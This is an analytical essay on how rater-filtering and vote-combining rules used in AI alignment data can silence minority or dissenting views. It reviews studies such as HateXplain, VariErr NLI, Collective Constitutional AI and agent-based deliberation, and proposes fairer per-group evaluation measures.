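Repeating a question can show whether dissent is stable. If two of the nine raters put privacy first, they should pick the privacy reply both times. Suppose instead that none of the nine had a settled view and each picked the privacy reply two times in nine. The panel would still often split about seven to two, but the dissenters would keep changing. If two people dissented the first time, the chance that exactly the same two would dissent the second time is (2/9)² × (7/9)⁷, or less than 1%.

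Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, and they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. They would put at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that raters don't answer from memory. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

Repeating a question measures how decisive raters are, not whether they have thought about it. If a rater picks one of two replies with probability p each time, independently, the chance of making the same choice twice is p² + (1 − p)².

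| Rater | Chance of picking safety each time | Chance of the same choice twice |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Is torn, but leans towards safety | 60% | 52% |
| Has a mild preference for safety | 75% | 63% |
| Has a firm preference for safety | 95% | 91% |
| Always clicks safety without reading | 100% | 100% |

No practical number of repeated questions would reliably distinguish a rater torn between privacy and safety from one who clicks at random. A rater who always clicks safety gets a perfect consistency score, and so does one who applies a single rule to every case without considering the details. A consistency filter would favour both over someone who takes privacy and safety seriously and finds the choice hard.

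One way to avoid mistaking torn raters for careless ones is to compare their answers to easy and hard questions. Someone who clicks at random should be inconsistent on both, while a torn person should be steady on the easy ones. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) used this contrast in a study where participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, facing the same decisions in ten sessions over two weeks. More than 90% of people agreed on the uncontroversial cases, and less than 75% agreed on the controversial ones. Models fitted to participants' answers from different sessions made significantly different predictions, which suggests that people may change how they decide from one session to the next.

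People can also change their minds for good reasons. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) surveyed participants about kidney patients in up to five sessions, and included the same six cases twice in every session. This helps separate a new opinion from a passing whim. Someone who gives one answer twice on Monday and the opposite answer twice on Thursday has probably changed their mind, but someone who gives both answers on Monday is probably torn or not paying attention. Only 404 of the 1,410 participants gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and they may well be more careful than most paid raters.

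### Predicting a rater's answers

A developer doesn't need to repeat questions if they can judge whether a person's answers to different questions are consistent. ARTICLE tries to do this by showing a language model ten of a rater's judgments and having it predict the rest. Dutta and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of online comments rated for offensiveness. With their preferred cutoff, it removed about 30% of raters from one dataset and 45% from the other. It generally kept more Democrats than Republicans or independents.

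Which raters would be removed depended partly on which language model Dutta and colleagues used. When each model flagged as inconsistent the half of raters who were hardest for it to predict, 75–81% of the raters flagged by one model were also flagged by another. All of the models' selections overlapped much less with CrowdTruth's, which supports Dutta and colleagues' view that consistency and agreement are different qualities.

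Dutta and colleagues measured success by how well a language model could then predict the combined labels of Democrats, of Republicans and of independents. By this standard, ARTICLE beat CrowdTruth for all three groups on both datasets. But removing people whose labels a language model predicts poorly tends to make the remaining labels easier for it to predict, so this result doesn't show that the people removed had no coherent view.

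In one of their examples, a rater marked as offensive a comment saying that abortion should be between a woman and God and calling the rioting ridiculous. The same rater accepted a comment saying that the state had no business deciding and attacking religious extremists. Dutta and colleagues call these labels inconsistent because both comments oppose government control of abortion. But a supporter of abortion rights who dislikes religious arguments could sincerely give both labels.

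*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses raters' backgrounds instead. Its statistical model is designed to remove noisy answers but keep systematic disagreements between groups. On artificial data, it recovered the groups' true answers better than traditional methods. However, it can recognise a minority view as systematic only if the people who hold it tend to share a background that the developer has recorded. If the panel's two dissenters had nothing in common except their concern for privacy, the model could treat their votes as noise.

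### Asking raters for their reasons

A more direct test is to ask people why they gave an answer, and later ask whether they still accept the reason. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this for a language task in *VariErr NLI*. Four raters read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They could give more than one label, but had to explain each in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

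Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error only if everyone who gave it later rejects their own explanation for it, so the majority can't turn a minority label into an error. In one case, the text said a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and a second sentence said inserts could cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction because the text mentions cents, not dollars. The rater later rejected this reason, but two of the other raters accepted it. Those two were wrong, because the text gives only the lowest price.

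The raters stood by 88.6% of their explanations. Removing the errors reduced the average number of different labels per pair of sentences from 1.76 to 1.50, so some of the original disagreement was error by the raters' own standards, but much of it remained. Keeping only the explanations that most of the other raters accepted would have reduced the average to 1.28, removing labels that the raters who chose them still defended.

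This is the most promising of these methods for protecting dissenters, but it is slow. Each rater spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or almost 20 minutes of combined work for each pair of sentences. The raters were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, and they are probably better than most crowd workers at explaining a label.

The method also hasn't been tested on values. People can invent a good reason for a careless choice or struggle to explain a sincere conviction. A dissenter who reads the majority's reasons may also give up her own view because she feels outnumbered. Weber-Genzel and colleagues reduced that pressure by hiding who wrote each explanation, but a rater who sees three explanations for one label and one for another can still tell which is more popular.

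Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the same data to find the source of the disagreement. When they defined an error as an answer that differed from the consensus, the chance of error varied more between sentence pairs than between raters. When they defined it as an answer the rater later rejected, almost all the variation was between raters. They conclude that the task is better described as having several valid interpretations than as having one shared truth.

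That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Some raters may reject their own explanations more often because they made more mistakes or are more self-critical, and neither would mean they had a different truth. A better sign of different interpretations is that certain pairs of raters regularly accepted or rejected each other's reasons, even after allowing for how strict each rater was. But Chew and colleagues acknowledge that people may also agree because they use the same mental shortcut or had the same training. With only four raters, one unusual person can also change the results considerably.

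### An experiment that could settle the question

Chew and colleagues give a useful account of what an experiment would have to separate. In simplified form, a rater's answer to an item has five parts:

answer = shared view of the item + the rater's own view of it + the item's difficulty + the rater's general habits + passing noise

If each rater answers each question only once, researchers can't distinguish the rater's own view from momentary noise. Chew and colleagues therefore recommend using more raters, having them all judge the same items, and repeating the judgments over time. An experiment on questions of value would also have to distinguish differences in values from differences in beliefs about the facts.

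To test the filters, a developer could recruit several hundred people to judge prompts like the parent's, along with some easy prompts on which nearly everyone agrees. The developer needs to know in advance who some of the spammers and dissenters are, so they could pay one group to answer as fast as possible without reading, and recruit another group with a known commitment to privacy, such as members of a digital rights organisation. The rest would be ordinary raters.

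Everyone would judge the prompts and give reasons, then judge the same prompts again at least a week later. Before the second round, a random half would read relevant evidence, such as how often reading a teenager's messages uncovers a serious danger and how teenagers react when they find out. The other half would read something unrelated. If dissent fell from 22% to 10% among those who read the evidence but stayed at 22% among the others, just over half of the dissent in the first group probably came from missing information. If dissent stayed at 22% in both groups, and mostly among the same people, a difference in values would be the better explanation.

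The developer would then apply each filter to the first round of answers and count how many planted spammers and known dissenters it removed. Most importantly, the developer would check whether the filtered answers predict both camps' informed second-round choices better than the unfiltered answers do. If a filter improves the predictions for the majority but worsens them for the privacy group, it has removed a view along with the noise. If it improves them for both, there would be much less reason to fear that this filter silences dissenters on this kind of question.

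People paid to imitate spammers in this experiment may not behave like real ones, and whoever selects the evidence could steer the raters. If there are moral facts, the experiment also wouldn't reveal whether an attentive, consistent and well-informed dissenter is still wrong about how much privacy matters. A developer needs to resolve that only if they treat raters as evidence about moral truth rather than as representatives, and collecting more ratings won't resolve it.

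## What each rule does to dissenting groups in practice

Munir and colleagues argue that labelling by consensus erases dissent. Measuring how much requires changing the combining rule or the raters and comparing the results. A few recent studies have done this with labels and trained models, and AI companies have tried ways of combining public input. Most of this work measures accuracy, toxicity or something else related to how dissenting groups fare, but not whether those groups get more of what they want.

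### Hateful or merely offensive

In HateXplain, three crowd workers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 49% of the training posts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* counts 950 contested posts in the test set. On 405 of these (43%), the workers were split only between "hateful" and "offensive".

The paper takes this as a sign that people draw the line for hate in different places. The pattern alone is weak evidence, because "offensive" lies between the other two labels and raters can disagree with it in either direction. The words raters highlighted to justify their labels are better evidence. When two raters gave one of these 405 posts different labels, their highlighted words overlapped about as much as when they gave it the same label (0.59 and 0.57, where 1 means identical). They seem to have noticed the same words and judged them differently,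 which doesn't look like carelessness.

HateXplain doesn't record raters' backgrounds, so we can't tell whether the outvoted rater often belongs to the group a post attacks. That could well happen, since Munir and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group.

The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. One learned the majority label for each post. Another learned each label's share of the vote, so a 2–1 split became 67% and 33%. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged these outputs to classify a post.

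| | Majority labels | Vote shares | One output per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all posts | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Accuracy on contested posts | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Predictions that match a minority rater on contested posts | 29% | 31% | 31% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on hateful/offensive splits | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Accuracy is at least 22 percentage points lower on contested posts than on unanimous ones, a gap that the overall figure hides. But accuracy here appears to mean agreement with the majority label, so a model that always predicted that label would score 100% without ever matching a dissenter's label. The low scores on contested posts therefore show that the majority's verdict is hard to predict, not that the model ignores the minority. The share of predictions that match a minority rater is more relevant, and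 it barely changes. The paper suggests this is because averaging the 106 outputs can remove whatever the model has learned about individual dissenters.

The rule did affect confidence. In a 2–1 split, the winning label has only 67% of the votes, so a model that gives a different label 71% confidence is badly overconfident. The version with one output per rater had much lower confidence in its mistakes, which would make it easier to send doubtful posts to a human moderator.

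The paper concludes that developers must fix the problem when they collect labels, for example by using a graded scale of harm and recruiting raters from the communities that hateful posts target. It acknowledges that recruiting these raters would expose them to more abuse. The experiment tested neither remedy.

### When several replies are acceptable

Asking raters to pick a winner can also hide agreement that several replies are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysians judged replies to 107 prompts about matters such as religion, language and work. Three raters marked each prompt's three replies as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), two or more raters accepted at least two of the replies. A rule that keeps only the most accepted reply would discard at least one other reply that most raters accepted on each of those prompts.

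One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three raters accepted a reply with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against the person's career. A single-winner rule would drop the second reply, even though most raters accepted it.

The 79% figure mostly reflects how often raters said yes. They accepted 65% of all replies, and if each rater had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The raters' written reasons are better evidence that they had real grounds for accepting several replies.

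The study also provides little evidence about minorities, because it counts a reply as lost only if a majority of raters accepted it. A reply that only one of three raters accepted doesn't count, even if that rater was the only one from the region in question. A panel could easily have only one rater from that region, because the researchers assigned prompts at random.

The researchers also did not train a reward model. A reward model fitted to votes would give two almost equally popular replies similar scores, so the runner-up would not be lost at that stage. It could be lost later if the developer optimised hard for the score.

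### Changing the raters, the scale and the rule

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, measured what such choices do to trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, giving 27,375 ratings in all. About three people rated each reply, and their ratings differed 85% of the time.

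The researchers then trained seven small open models, mostly with direct preference optimization (DPO), and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of their replies from 0 to 1. The table shows how much less toxic the first version was than the second in each comparison.

| Choice | Versions compared | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of disagreement | Every rating / unanimous ratings only | 0.203 |
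| Training method | DPO / group relative policy optimization | 0.139 |
| Treatment of disagreement | Every rating / majority label | 0.084 |
| Rating scale | Five points / two points | 0.044 |
| Raters | Women / men | 0.035 |

How disagreement was handled changed the models' behaviour most. Training on every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the original models, while training only on unanimous ratings lowered it by 0.039. Some of this gap may come from the amount of training data, which probably differed greatly between the two versions. Keeping every toxicity rating leaves 5,475 judgments, but if raters differ on 85% of replies, requiring unanimity leaves only about 260 of the 1,761 replies.

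Comparing only the rules that produce one label per reply is fairer. Averaging the ratings lowered toxicity by 0.229, taking the majority label by 0.158, and using a single rater's label by 0.146. On this measure, the majority label was hardly better than a single rater's.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, even though it also merges the dissenter's rating with the others into a single number. This may be because averaging preserves some of the strength of people's views. If two raters are neutral about whether a reply is toxic (3 on the scale) and the third strongly agrees that it is (5), the majority label is 3 but the average rounds to 4.

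Keeping every rating produced the least toxic models. On a general-knowledge test, these models scored between 1.8 percentage points lower and 2.5 points higher than the originals. Training for both low toxicity and emotional awareness reduced toxicity less than training for low toxicity alone (0.159 versus 0.243).

The loss in agreement is unknown because the groups that supplied the ratings did not judge the trained models, which also makes the results for different groups hard to interpret. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, and models trained on men's ratings were slightly more toxic. Models trained on ratings from White or liberal participants scored about 0.05 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on ratings from Black or conservative participants. But GPT-4o-mini assigned the emotional awareness scores. If its standard resembles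 that of White and liberal raters, models trained on their ratings would score higher even if each model suited its own group perfectly.

People within each group also disagreed about toxicity, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even replacing an all-male panel with an all-female one changed toxicity less than replacing majority labels with averages. A developer who recruits a more varied panel but keeps the majority vote may therefore change the model's behaviour very little.

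### Principles that every camp accepts

*Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help set the rules for a chatbot by proposing principles and voting on each other's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. Polis found two clusters of opinion.

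Anthropic selected principles using a rule called group-aware consensus, which favours statements that every cluster accepts. It multiplies the clusters' rates of agreement:

score = product over the clusters of (votes to agree + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep a cluster with very few votes from having a rate of exactly 0% or 100%. Suppose the nine raters vote on three principles for the parent's request. All nine support "suggest talking to the teenager". Of the other two principles, seven raters support only "put safety first" and two support only "put privacy first".

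| Statement | Score if Polis sees one cluster | Score if Polis sees two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Put safety first | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Put privacy first | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Suggest talking to the teenager | 0.91 | 0.67 |

With two clusters, the dissenters can block the majority's principle but can't get their own adopted. This gives them something close to a veto, whereas a proportional rule would give them a share of the result. They have this power only if Polis puts them in their own cluster. If it groups them into a larger one, "put safety first" does well despite their objections. With only two clusters for about 1,000 people, many smaller groups must have been placed in larger clusters.

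Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. The first showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, and the two performed about equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The experiment varied the source of the principles and did not compare group-aware consensus with another voting rule, so the rule's effect on dissenters is inferred from its formula, not measured.

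In its 2025 collective alignment project, OpenAI changed its Model Spec in response to some of the disagreements. But it worked mainly on preferences that participants shared, so a minority view could remain in the published data without affecting the default. The 80% agreement with the Model Spec doesn't show how often a minority group agreed with it. If the participants had been divided like the panel, the larger group could have agreed 90% of the time and the smaller group 45%, and the total would still have been 80%.

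### Agents that argue for people

A statement can lose a vote before anyone hears the reasons for it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested a process that gives each person an AI agent to argue for them. The agent interviews the person, then discusses a policy with other people's agents while another AI system writes and revises a draft.

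The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people had to write three to ten rules for groups of AI agents. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies and in 69% of policies from groups they had not joined. Agreement was easy, partly because a list of rules can include something for everyone.

Anthis and colleagues forced a choice by having agents divide a budget among four priorities. For privacy, these were consent, limits on government surveillance, using less personal data, and ownership of one's data. The researchers measured influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one each simulated person wanted. They added up the differences across the four priorities and subtracted half the total from 100. If a person wanted 70% for consent and 30% for ownership, and the group chose 50% for each,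 the match would be 80.

Across 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Speaking later in each round also helped. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the others, and those running on Mistral Large had less. Instructions to be more analytical made no significant difference. Exaggerating a preference worked less well than stating it accurately.

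In a second experiment with 6,000 discussions, using only Google's Gemini models, the final budget matched people's wishes 6.2 points better in groups where they had an agent than in groups where they didn't. Each additional 10 words per message added 0.36 points, so an agent told to write 100 words instead of 5 would gain about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of having an agent at all. Giving everyone one agent therefore doesn't give everyone equal influence. Members of a minority will lose some influence if they tend to give their agents politer or briefer instructions.

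These results come from simulated people. In a separate experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of setting a budget. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they talked with four AI agents themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single AI system. On a satisfaction questionnaire, having an agent closed 68% of the gap between the single system and taking part directly. It closed 58% of the gap when participants compared the three processes side by side, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

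Only one real person took part in each discussion, so the experiment can't show how a human minority fares against a human majority. Anthis and colleagues report average influence and satisfaction but don't give separate results for people whose priorities few others shared. One participant complained, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled", but nobody counted how often that happened to people in the minority.

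Dissent can also disappear because dissenters change their minds. Participants' preferred budgets moved by 15.4 points on average when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Some participants may have heard a good argument, and others may have given in to four agents that disagreed with them. Some of the movement may be noise, since people often give different answers when asked the same question twice.

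### Errors that cancel out

Wu and Bodhwani give an example of a model that swaps the views of two equally sized groups. One group splits 80/20 and the other 20/80, but the model predicts 20/80 for the first and 80/20 for the second. These errors cancel out across the whole population, so a developer who calculates total variation, the distance that Anthis and colleagues used for budgets, only at that level will get zero and miss the problem. Within each group, the distance is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

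When groups differ in size, a model's estimate can be correct in total but much less accurate for the smaller group. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population and the model overestimates the minority's support for A by 60 points. If it also underestimates the majority's support by about 6.7 points, the errors cancel and the total is correct. A developer who checked only the total and the majority would probably be satisfied with this model.

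Averages across groups can mislead too. If a model is wrong 5% of the time for 900 people and 40% of the time for another 100, its average error rate is 8.5% if every person counts equally but 22.5% if both groups do. Wu and Bodhwani think the choice of average should depend on what the developer claims. A developer who claims to predict the population can report the first figure, but one who claims to serve every group needs to report at least the second, and preferably the worst group's result as well.

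### What a fair test would report

The right measures depend on whether a system should predict people's answers, adapt to a stated view or give everyone one default. A developer who says that a combining rule treats minorities fairly should report these for each group, with and without the rule:

| Measure | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Distance between the group's answers and the model's predictions for it | Errors that cancel out in the total |
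| Answers that some members give but the model never does | A minority view within the group that has disappeared |
| Accuracy and confidence on unanimous and contested questions separately | Good results on easy questions that hide failures on disputed ones |
| Difference between groups' predicted answers, compared with the actual difference | Groups that the model makes too similar or too different |
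| How often members accept the default reply, and how often they get their first choice | A default that consistently favours other people |

The second measure is necessary because the total variation distance can be small even when a model omits a view entirely. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% has a distance of only 0.1, but it never gives the answer that one member in ten chose.

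Tests of a model that adapts to a stated group or viewpoint should check that its answers move closer to what members of that group say, not just that they change. Tests should also include questions on which groups agree, because a model that gives different answers for different groups on those questions is relying on stereotypes.

All of these figures need margins of error. If half of a sample of 1,000 accept a reply, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way. For the 54 conservative Hispanic men in the jury-learning data, it is about 13 points, so an apparent improvement of 8 points for a group that size could easily be chance. Wu and Bodhwani recommend publishing the size of each group and how the developer chose the people, collected their judgments and obtained the model's answers.

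In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in their ratings, or 7% with combinations of traits included. Traits could explain only a limited share, because most of the variation came from differences between the prompts. Even so, a test that compared only men with women, or liberals with conservatives, would miss much of the disagreement.

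A developer should therefore also group people by their answers. On the panel, the developer would report how often the two people who put privacy first accept the chatbot's replies, even if they have nothing else in common. To avoid choosing groups that fit the result, the developer should identify the groups from one set of questions and test the chatbot on another.
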